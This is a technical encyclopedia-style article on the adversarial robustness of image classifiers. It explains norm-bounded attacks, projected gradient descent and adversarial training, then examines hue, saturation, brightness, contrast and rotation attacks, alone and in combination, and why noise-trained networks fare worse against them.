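# Adversarial robustness to combined semantic image changes

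## Adversarial examples, norm bounds and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial robustness is the degree to which it keeps returning the right label when somebody alters the picture to fool it. Most research concerns pixel noise too faint for a person to notice. A smaller body of work concerns changes that a person sees at once but disregards, such as a shift of hue, a darker exposure or a tilt of a few degrees. These changes, called semantic perturbations, leave the object recognisable while altering nearly every pixel, sometimes by a lot, and an attacker can apply several of them to the same picture in sequence. Training against faint noise gives rather little protection from semantic perturbations, but the attacks and defences built for them reuse most of the methods developed for noise.

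In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the interest in faint noise to a result by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group took images that a state-of-the-art network labelled correctly and changed them so slightly that people typically could not see the difference, yet the network gave the changed images different labels. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake of this kind.

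### Classifiers, losses and threat models

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. It also converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. For a picture of a cat, a probability of 0.9 for "cat" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over many labelled images is low, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the loss is high.

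A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. Without such a limit the attacker would always win, because they could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers typically choose the set so that every altered image keeps the original's true label. The paper also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely, including its weights. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because a defence that works only when the attacker lacks that knowledge is hard to rely on.

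### Measuring a perturbation with a norm

The most common threat model limits the size of the perturbation, which requires a definition of size. We can illustrate this with a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness level from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Altered | 108 | 142 | 204 | 50 |
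| Difference | +8 | −8 | +4 | 0 |

The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference, here 8. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, so 8 + 8 + 4 + 0 = 20. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, so √(64 + 64 + 16 + 0) = 12. A norm-bounded threat model allows every perturbation whose chosen norm is at most a fixed budget, written ε.

Models usually work with pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, so a budget of 8 levels is written as 8/255. Under the L-infinity norm, this budget lets an attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change 3,072 values.

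An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across all values. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker move all 3,072 values in an image by only about 2 levels each, or move a single value by half its range. Brightening an image evenly by a tenth of the full range exceeds both the L2 and L-infinity budgets, since it moves each value by about 25 levels, three times the L-infinity limit.

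### Projected gradient descent

The budget allows far too many images to try them all. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the basis of both attack and defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The following example uses their settings for training on CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2, and follows one pixel value of 100.

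1. Add random noise that fits the budget. The value might start at 103.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy image, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to the image. For every pixel value, the gradient tells whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
3. Move every value by one step in the direction that raises the loss. If that direction is up, 103 becomes 105.
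4. Project back into the budget. After two more upward steps the value would stand at 109, which is outside the permitted range of 92 to 108, so the attack resets it to 108.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, α for the step size, θ for the weights, L for the loss and y for the correct label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

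The formula uses only the sign of the gradient. An L-infinity bound limits the change to each value separately, so changing one value by the maximum amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The older fast gradient sign method applies the same formula in a single large step.

The loss has many local maxima around an image, so PGD could in principle get stuck at a low one when a much higher one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar loss values, and conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

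PGD, as people usually run it, can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that a badly chosen step size weakens the attack. So does the cross-entropy loss when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient then rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% once they added other kinds of attack. The defence had obscured the gradient that the first attack relied on without making the network hard to fool.

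### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, PGD first finds a high-loss version of every image, and the weights then take an ordinary training step on those versions, with the original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem, where S is the set of allowed perturbations δ and E is the average over images and labels:

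$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If training brought the outer loss near zero, no perturbation in S could fool the model, whatever method the attacker used. The formula allows S to be something other than a ball of small noise, and later defences against semantic changes keep the formula but define S differently.

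In practice the loss does not get near zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training at a budget of 8 levels, it scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Networks trained only on one-step examples at this budget learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

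Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty for how far the prediction moves between the clean image and its worst perturbed version. Raising the weight increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. At the setting they favoured for CIFAR-10, the model scored 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% against 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

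According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, because an attack has to finish before each weight update.

### Two ways to keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. The two need not add up to 100%, because attack success rate excludes images that the model misclassified before the attack.

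Results from Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, make a good example. They attacked two classifiers by shifting the hue of pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Out of every 1,000 test images, an ordinary network classified 761 correctly before the attack and 509 after it. A network that they had trained on combined perturbations classified 600 correctly before and 510 after. The robust accuracies, 50.9% and 51.0%, are practically equal. The attack success rates are not: 252 of 761 is about 33%, and 90 of 600 is 15%. (The arithmetic assumes that every image classified correctly after the attack was also correct before it.)

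The attack success rate measures only the damage done by the attacker, but it can make a poor model look robust. For example, a model that answers "cat" to everything has an attack success rate of zero. Robust accuracy avoids this problem, but it counts ordinary mistakes together with those caused by the attack, so it needs to be reported with clean accuracy.

Both numbers also depend on how strong the attack was. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, and any real attack gives only an upper bound, since a stronger one might find errors it missed. To address this, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image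 counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, a relatively small drop among the models tested.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues fixed the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They also excluded some kinds of model, such as those that randomise their answers, because these tend to make attacks harder to run without making the model much harder to fool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across four of the leaderboard's tracks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L-infinity budget scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images,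 compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary classifier. Robustness under this threat model has improved a lot since 2017, but some loss of clean accuracy remains.

### What the norms stood in for

Researchers use norm bounds such as 8/255 to approximate "a change that doesn't alter what the picture shows" or, more strictly, "a change that a person wouldn't notice", not to describe the limits of real attackers. Neither idea has a definition that a computer can check, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason that work on adversarial examples typically uses bounded perturbations. Mądry and colleagues chose their perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity and named fuller notions of similarity as a direction for later work.

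The norm is a very convenient substitute. The threat model can be stated with one number, ε, and the projection step in PGD is a simple formula for L-infinity and L2. Two groups that use the same dataset and ε can compare results directly, which made a leaderboard possible. But Croce and colleagues, who run that leaderboard, call robustness to small norm-bounded noise "necessary but not sufficient".

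Gilmer and colleagues argue that most defence papers that appealed to security studied a game with no clear link to any real attacker. They contrast this game with the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the frame or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate visible changes as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change a content-preserving perturbation, a category that also covers shifts of hue, brightness or angle.

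### One type, a union of types, a composition of types

If the attacker can make more than one kind of change, the threat model must also specify how those changes may be combined.

An attacker limited to a single perturbation type can, for example, only rotate the photograph, by any angle between −10 and 10 degrees. That range is the perturbation interval of the rotation.

With a union of types, the attacker may either rotate the photograph or add noise of up to 8/255, whichever works better on that photograph, but may not do both. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines the error rate under such an attacker as the error over the union of the separate perturbation sets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) puts this kind of union, for several Lp norms, into the inner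 maximum of the min-max objective.

With a composition of types, the attacker may shift the hue of the car, rotate the result, and add noise to that. Each change acts on the output of the one before. Hsiung and colleagues write it as nested functions, where each A is one kind of change and each δ its strength, which must stay within that change's own interval:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A_n(\cdots A_2(A_1(x; \delta_1); \delta_2) \cdots; \delta_n)$$

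Order is now part of the attack, since a rotation also turns and resamples any noise already in the picture.

If every interval includes the setting that changes nothing, a composition allows everything that the union of the same types allows, so true robust accuracy under the composition is either equal to or lower than under the union. Tramèr and Boneh partly answer whether it must be lower. They studied an attacker who splits one budget between two types, such as 30% of the permitted noise and 70% of the permitted rotation. Against a linear classifier, this attacker gains nothing by mixing two kinds of Lp noise instead of using the more damaging kind alone. They proved that mixing L-infinity noise with rotation and translation does give an advantage on the simple synthetic data they analysed, and they saw the same pattern in neural networks trained on real images. The composed attacker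 of Hsiung and colleagues is less restricted, because each change in the sequence may use its whole interval.

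## Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation as attacks

Hsiung and colleagues use five semantic perturbations, each with a single parameter for the whole image, such as an angle or a brightness offset. An attacker who uses only one of them chooses one number, compared with 3,072 for noise on a CIFAR-10 image. For each parameter, they use the same interval on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, as listed in the *Supplementary Material* to their paper. The table shows the effect of both ends of each interval on an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 on the 0–1 scale.

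| Perturbation | Interval | Pixel at the lower end | Pixel at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | −π to π | 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.80, 0.52, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.28, 0.02 |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.56, 0.28, 0.14 | 1.00, 0.52, 0.26 |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | moves and blends with its neighbours | moves and blends with its neighbours |

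### Colour and light

The hue and saturation attacks first convert the image to HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). The orange pixel has a hue of 20 degrees, a saturation of 0.75 and a value of 0.8.

The hue attack turns the colour wheel by the same angle for every pixel. Hsiung and colleagues write it as follows, where clip cuts off anything outside the stated range:

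$$x_H' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,2\pi]}(x_H + \delta_H)$$

Rotating the hue by 120 degrees makes the pixel green by moving its three original values to different channels, giving 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Red drops by 153 levels out of 255, about nineteen times what an L-infinity budget of 8 allows. Greys, black and white have no hue, so they don't change.

The clip in this formula is probably a mistake, and the table above assumes it is. Hue is circular, so 0 and 2π are both red. Turning the orange pixel back by 60 degrees should change its hue to −40 degrees, which is the same as 320 degrees, a pink. The printed formula instead gives 0, a red, for this pixel and every other pixel that started below 60 degrees. A shift at either end of the interval would turn half the colour wheel red. Other implementations, such as PyTorch's *adjust_hue*, wrap the hue around, and an interval of exactly one full turn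 makes most sense if hue wraps. The code that Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues released as *Composite-Adv* may not follow the printed formula, because it requires Kornia, an image-processing library with its own hue function.

The saturation attack multiplies, so a grey pixel stays grey whatever the factor:

$$x_S' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_S \cdot \delta_S)$$

The brightness and contrast attacks work directly on the red, green and blue values. Brightness adds a constant and contrast multiplies by one:

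$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \delta_B) \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x \cdot \delta_C)$$

An offset of 0.2 is 51 levels and sets every value above 0.8 to 1, which erases detail in bright areas. The brightness attack also changes saturation. The orange pixel's saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.6 at the upper end of the offset range and rises to 1 at the lower end.

"Contrast" is a slightly misleading name for the multiplication, because most people would expect a contrast control to push light and dark areas apart or pull them together. Pulling our pixel's values towards a mid-grey of 0.5 with a factor of 0.7 would give 0.71, 0.43 and 0.29, so the two darker values would rise. Multiplying by 0.7 darkens all three values, to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.14.

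Image libraries define contrast differently. Kornia multiplies the raw pixel values, and its documentation notes that other libraries do not. Kornia also documents the same multiplication, under another function name, as a brightness change. In MMCV, a contrast factor of 0 gives a solid grey picture, whereas multiplying by 0 would give a black one. The contrast attack uses multiplication, so it largely does the same thing as the brightness attack, making the picture lighter or darker. Unless pixel values are clipped, it changes only the value channel and leaves hue and saturation alone.

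### Rotation

Rotation moves pixels instead of recolouring them. For a square image with its centre at (c, c), a rotation by θ sends the pixel at (i, j) to

$$i' = c + \cos\theta\,(i-c) + \sin\theta\,(j-c), \qquad j' = c - \sin\theta\,(i-c) + \cos\theta\,(j-c)$$

The result rarely falls exactly on a pixel. A pixel ten columns from the centre, turned by 10 degrees, ends up 9.85 columns and 1.74 rows away. Software usually works backwards: for each pixel of the new image it finds the matching point in the old one and mixes the four pixels around that point. Bilinear interpolation weights each of the four by how close it is. For a point at column 9.85 and row 1.74, the weights are:

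- 0.63 for column 10, row 2
- 0.22 for column 10, row 1
- 0.11 for column 9, row 2
- 0.04 for column 9, row 1

If the nearest of these pixels has a red value of 0.8 and the other three are background pixels with a red value of 0.2, the new value is 0.58. Rotation therefore softens edges as well as tilting the picture. The weights change smoothly with the angle, so an attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the angle.

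A rotated square also no longer fills its frame. A turn of 10 degrees leaves about 7% of the frame empty and a turn of 30 degrees about 15%, all at the corners. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, filled these areas with black. They studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. To check whether the classifier failed only because part of the picture had left the frame, they put each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing could leave, and trained new networks on these padded images. The worst rotation and shift still cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55%, so lost content was not the main cause.

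A network's score under rotation depends partly on how the software fills the corners that rotation leaves empty. When Engstrom and colleagues filled them with a mirror image of the border, networks trained with one kind of fill did significantly worse on the other.

### Tuning one parameter by gradient

Hsiung and colleagues tune each parameter with component-wise PGD (Comp-PGD), which applies the PGD update from the previous section to one number instead of to every pixel value. With a and b for the ends of the interval, α for the step size, A for the perturbation and F for the classifier, the update is

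$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}\Big(\delta^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(F(A(x;\delta^t)),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random value in the interval. To get the gradient, it computes how the loss depends on each pixel value, multiplies by how fast that value changes with the parameter, and adds up the products. For brightness, this is the sum of the pixel gradients, excluding values clipped to 0 or 1. Many terms cancel, because brightening one part of the picture may raise the loss while brightening another lowers it.

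In their tests, Hsiung and colleagues take up to ten steps, stopping as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. Each step is an eighth of the interval, or 2.5 degrees for rotation. A search that starts at 3 degrees and keeps finding an upward slope moves to 5.5, then 8, then 10.5, which is clipped to 10.

A GitHub repository called *semantic adversarial examples* reimplements the five attacks and shows some of the values that such a search finds. The hue attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.72% to 81.65%, close to the 81.8% that Hsiung and colleagues report for a similar network. The repository shows five successful examples per attack, and six of the 25 use a value exactly at an end of the interval. Others needed only very small changes. A rotation of 0.383 degrees, which moves pixels at the edge of the picture by about a tenth of a pixel, changed a prediction from ship to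 frog. Darkening an image by 0.023, or six levels, changed another from airplane to bird, and this would fit within the usual L-infinity budget. The network was presumably close to misclassifying images like these already.

### When gradients fail

Getting stuck at a low local peak in the loss is a minor problem for pixel noise, as Mądry and colleagues found with their random restarts. Engstrom and colleagues found that it is a serious one for rotations and shifts. They compared three ways of finding the worst combination of one angle and two shifts:

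- a gradient search with 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range
- ten random combinations, keeping the one on which the network did worst
- a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| | Clean | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random | Grid |
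|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets and require no knowledge of the network's weights. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with gradients alone would have given a robust accuracy of 63%, when the true figure was below 3%.

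To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images against angle and shift. The plots had many low peaks, and on MNIST they had large flat areas where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fooled an ImageNet network didn't form one continuous range either. The network could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one, then misclassify it again at a larger one still. They suspect that having so few parameters makes this worse. When a search over thousands of pixel values can't improve in one direction, it can usually try others, but a search over one angle can only increase or decrease it.

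A grid search could miss an angle that fools the model if it lies between two grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search was the strongest attack on rotations and shifts, and found that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, tested on some of its models, lowered accuracy only slightly further.

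Hsiung and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that Comp-PGD, their gradient-based attack, is clearly stronger than grid search and needs much less computation, but they compared the two on all five perturbations together, in a fixed order. With ten values per parameter, a grid over five parameters has 100,000 combinations, so it has to be coarse. The result supports using gradients when there are many parameters to set, but it doesn't show that Comp-PGD finds the worst value of any one of them. They also plotted the path of Comp-PGD from 20 random starts for each single attack, and concluded from the endpoints that it helps to find high losses. That is a weaker claim than finding the highest loss, and they describe the loss as highly complex and non-convex.

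Differences in settings may explain part of the disagreement. Hsiung and colleagues allow only a third of the rotation that Engstrom and colleagues do, and no shifts, so there is less room for separate peaks. Hsiung and colleagues also take much larger steps relative to the interval, 12.5% compared with 1%, which can jump over a small peak. With steps that large, the search moves between a few angles 2.5 degrees apart rather than really following a slope. Testing nine evenly spaced angles would cover the whole interval at that spacing without computing any gradients.

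A grid is therefore the better test for a single parameter. Checking every tenth of a degree from −10 to 10 takes 201 runs of the classifier per image, which is practical for a test set. Without such a check, it's best to treat Comp-PGD's scores for single semantic attacks as possibly loose upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Random colour shifts

Random search had already worked well for colour attacks. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) looked for altered images that a person would label the same as the originals but a classifier would not, however much the pixels had changed. They drew on psychological research showing that people name objects by shape more than by colour, a tendency called "shape bias". Their attack therefore changes only hue and saturation and keeps the value channel, which they took to carry the object's structure. They shifted all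 pixels by the same amount because changing each one independently would have produced visible noise.

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image and stops at the first that fools the classifier. It draws each hue shift from the whole colour wheel. The saturation shift starts at zero and its permitted range grows with every try, so the attack tends to find natural-looking images before garish ones. The shift is added to the saturation, whereas Hsiung and colleagues multiply the saturation. By the last tries, the shift can be almost anything between −1 and 1, which is enough to turn a colourful picture grey or give a grey one strong colours.

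Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shift attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG16, a standard network of the time, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The noise-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored only 8.4% under the attack. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images as well as the originals, its accuracy under attack was 69.1%. They also tried to make the ordinary VGG16 choose particular wrong classes and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, which averages to more than three of the nine wrong classes per image.

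These numbers are far worse than the 81.8% accuracy that Hsiung and colleagues report for an ordinary network under their hue attack, which also covers the whole colour wheel. The wide saturation range must account for some of the gap, and the networks differ. The search method may also matter. Hosseini and Poovendran fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of images with one random hue shift and no change of saturation, while Hsiung and colleagues fooled their ResNet-50 on 14.4% with ten gradient steps. The comparison is loose, partly because the first figure may include images that VGG16 already got wrong, but a working search should do much better than a single guess.

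Hue is also awkward for Comp-PGD to search. Each step is 45 degrees, so the search can easily jump over a narrow range of hues that fool the model. The search also stops at π, although hue wraps around to −π and the loss may keep rising beyond that point.

### Flow fields and colour functions

Other attacks also move or recolour pixels but use many more parameters. Xiao and colleagues replaced rotation with a flow field, which gives every pixel its own small displacement. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the attack optimises these displacements to cause a mistake while keeping the field smooth, so that neighbouring pixels move together and the picture bends slightly instead of breaking up. A CIFAR-10 image needs 2,048 parameters, a horizontal and a vertical shift for each of its 1,024 pixels. That is too many for a grid search, so the attack needs gradients from the target network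 or a substitute. Hsiung and colleagues note that the attack can take a lot of computation, and chose single-parameter changes for their own.

ReColorAdv, by Laidlaw and Feizi, learns a function that maps each colour to another and applies it to every pixel, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) explains. A hue shift is a simple function of this kind, because it rotates all hues by the same angle. ReColorAdv can also change some colours and not others, such as making the reds slightly more orange while leaving the blues alone. Pixels of the same colour always get the same new colour, so the attack can't add speckle to a plain surface. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), ReColorAdv works in the CIELUV colour space, which Laidlaw and Feizi chose because equal distances in red, green and blue don't look equally large to people.

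These attacks give the attacker more freedom within a smaller visible change, while the five single-parameter attacks make large changes of a very restricted kind. A full turn of the colour wheel is easy to see, and using it as an attack depends entirely on the assumption that people disregard it.

### Whether the label survives

Hosseini and Poovendran state this assumption formally. If Ω(x) is the label that human vision gives to an image, the altered image x* must satisfy

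$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

No program can compute Ω, so each attack replaces the first condition with a rule about the image, such as keeping the value channel unchanged or limiting changes to a fixed interval.

How well the rule works for hue depends on the classes. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as frog and truck, and a purple frog is still a frog. The rule works less well on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include lemon and orange, red fox and grey fox, and many bird species, such as goldfinch and indigo bunting, that people tell apart largely by colour. A hue shift that turns a goldfinch blue removes evidence about its species, so a classifier that changes its answer may be making a mistake that a person would make too. Such images probably account for some of the accuracy that an ordinary network loses under the hue attack on ImageNet, but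 measuring how much would require human judgements of the altered images.

The everyday examples in *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) fit some perturbation intervals better than others. *CARBEN* compares a brightness attack to adjusting a camera's aperture, which seems fair for moderate changes. It compares hue and saturation attacks to putting a filter on the lens. But a filter blocks some of the light, so it can tint a whole scene but can't turn red things green and green things blue at the same time, as a 120-degree hue shift does.

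The risk from brightness and contrast changes depends on the picture. Lowering the brightness by 0.2 turns every value below 0.2 black. A photograph of a sunny beach loses little, but one taken at night may lose most of its content. The "contrast" attack can also darken an image, so combining the two can black out more of it. Multiplying by 0.7 and then subtracting 0.2 blackens all values that started below about 0.29. Rotation by 10 degrees is the safest of the five attacks because people often hold cameras at a slight angle, though Hosseini and Poovendran object that black corners and tilted objects can look unnatural.

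An attack can also adapt its limits to the image. ColorFool, another colour attack, first divides the picture into regions by content and identifies those where colour matters most to people, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*. *Natural Color Fool* adds that ColorFool leaves colour changes unrestricted only in regions where people are insensitive to them. The five attacks of Hsiung and colleagues each use the same interval for every picture, which makes results easy to compare but doesn't account for colour mattering more in some pictures than in others.

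## Why robustness to norm-bounded noise does not carry over

The images allowed by a norm budget form a ball around the original, and most semantic perturbations fall far outside it. A network can therefore be perfectly robust inside the ball and still fail on a darker or tilted copy of the image. More surprisingly, experiments show that networks trained against norm-bounded noise (called norm-trained below) often do worse under semantic attack than ordinary networks.

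### Distance from the original image

The example here is a 32 × 32 image filled with the orange of the previous section (red 0.80, green 0.40, blue 0.20). The table lists four changes that Hsiung and colleagues allow and compares the size of each on this image with the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

| Change | L-infinity size | Multiple of 8/255 | L2 size | Multiple of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation × 1.3 | 46/255 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 14 |
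| Brightness + 0.2 | 51/255 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 22 |
| Contrast × 0.7 | 61/255 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 18 |
| Hue, 120 degrees | 153/255 | 19 | 23.9 | 48 |

If no value hits 0 or 1, the brightness attack changes each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.2, so its L2 size is 0.2 × √3072, or about 11.1. The L2 multiples are larger than the L-infinity ones because these attacks change nearly every value.

How much a rotation changes pixel values depends on the picture. Rotating the flat orange square changes only its corners. In a more detailed picture, a 10-degree rotation moves a pixel that is 15 pixels from the centre by 2 × 15 × sin(5°), or about 2.6 pixels. If a sharp edge between black and white passes through that spot, some values there change by the full 255 levels. With bilinear interpolation, a rotation of roughly 0.12 degrees moves the edge by about 0.03 of a pixel, which is enough to exceed the L-infinity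 budget.

The ball contains the mildest semantic changes, such as darkening an image evenly by a few levels. But shifts of up to 8 levels make up only 16% of the brightness interval, and a guarantee for the ball does not cover the other 84%.

Making the norm ball bigger doesn't solve the problem. A budget of 51/255 would cover the brightness attack, but it would also let the attacker change every pixel value independently by up to 51 levels. The hue change in the table needs 153/255, which is more than half the range. With half the range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can be robust to that. A semantic attack changes pixel values by large amounts but only in a few coordinated ways, and a ball big enough to contain all of those changes also contains many images with no recognisable content.

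Robustness doesn't carry over reliably between norms either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity noise of up to 4/255, and it had 71.0% accuracy under that noise. Their reported averages imply only about 19% accuracy under L1 noise with a budget of 2000/255, which is enough to move about eight color values across their full range.

For geometric reasons, robustness to norm-bounded noise does not guarantee robustness to changes that move an image outside the norm ball, but a network trained on such noise could still learn something that helps it there. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

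### Norm-trained networks under semantic attack

Hsiung and colleagues applied all five semantic perturbations in sequence, using an algorithm to choose the most damaging order. The table shows results for two standard network designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-34. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. "Mądry" stands for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which used L-infinity noise, as did TRADES.

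| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 53.6% |
| | Mądry | 87.0% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | ordinary | 94.0% | 29.9% | 68.3% |
| | TRADES | 84.9% | 8.1% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 72.9% |
| | Mądry | 62.4% | 9.0% | 85.6% |
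| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | ordinary | 95.4% | 68.7% | 28.0% |
| | TRADES | 90.3% | 34.7% | 61.6% |

In all four comparisons, the norm-trained network had at most about half the robust accuracy of the ordinary one. Two more norm-trained WideResNets scored 9.8% and 7.9% on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet network trained with a faster version of adversarial training scored 3.6%. Attacks also succeeded more often against the norm-trained networks, so the mistakes these networks made before the attack do not fully explain the gap.

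The ranking reverses when the attacker can add L-infinity noise to the sequence. Every ordinary network falls to 0.2% or below, while the norm-trained networks in the table keep 3.7% and 1.5% on CIFAR-10, 2.8% on ImageNet and 10.6% on SVHN. Norm training still helps against an attacker who uses noise, but not much when the noise is combined with semantic changes.

The single attacks show where the harm is concentrated. These are attack success rates for the ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the WideResNet-34s on SVHN:

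| | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 14.4% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, norm-trained | 19.3% | 2.6% | 9.3% | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 34.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet, norm-trained | 39.9% | 6.7% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.7% | 6.2% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| SVHN, norm-trained | 4.0% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 14.9% | 8.0% |

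Training against norm-bounded noise increased the success rate of every attack on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, it made the contrast attack about five times as successful and the brightness attack three and a half times as successful, but raised the rotation attack's success rate by only about a sixth.

Some of this gap could come from the attack itself. Comp-PGD follows gradients, and adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother, so the search may work better on norm-trained networks and miss more errors in ordinary ones. Hsiung and colleagues also tried tuning all five parameters at once instead of one at a time. This attack was weaker, but it still succeeded more often on the norm-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, 46.3% against 30.9%. However, it also follows gradients, so it could have the same bias. Testing a fine grid of values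 for brightness alone would take little compute and would show how much of the gap is real for brightness changes.

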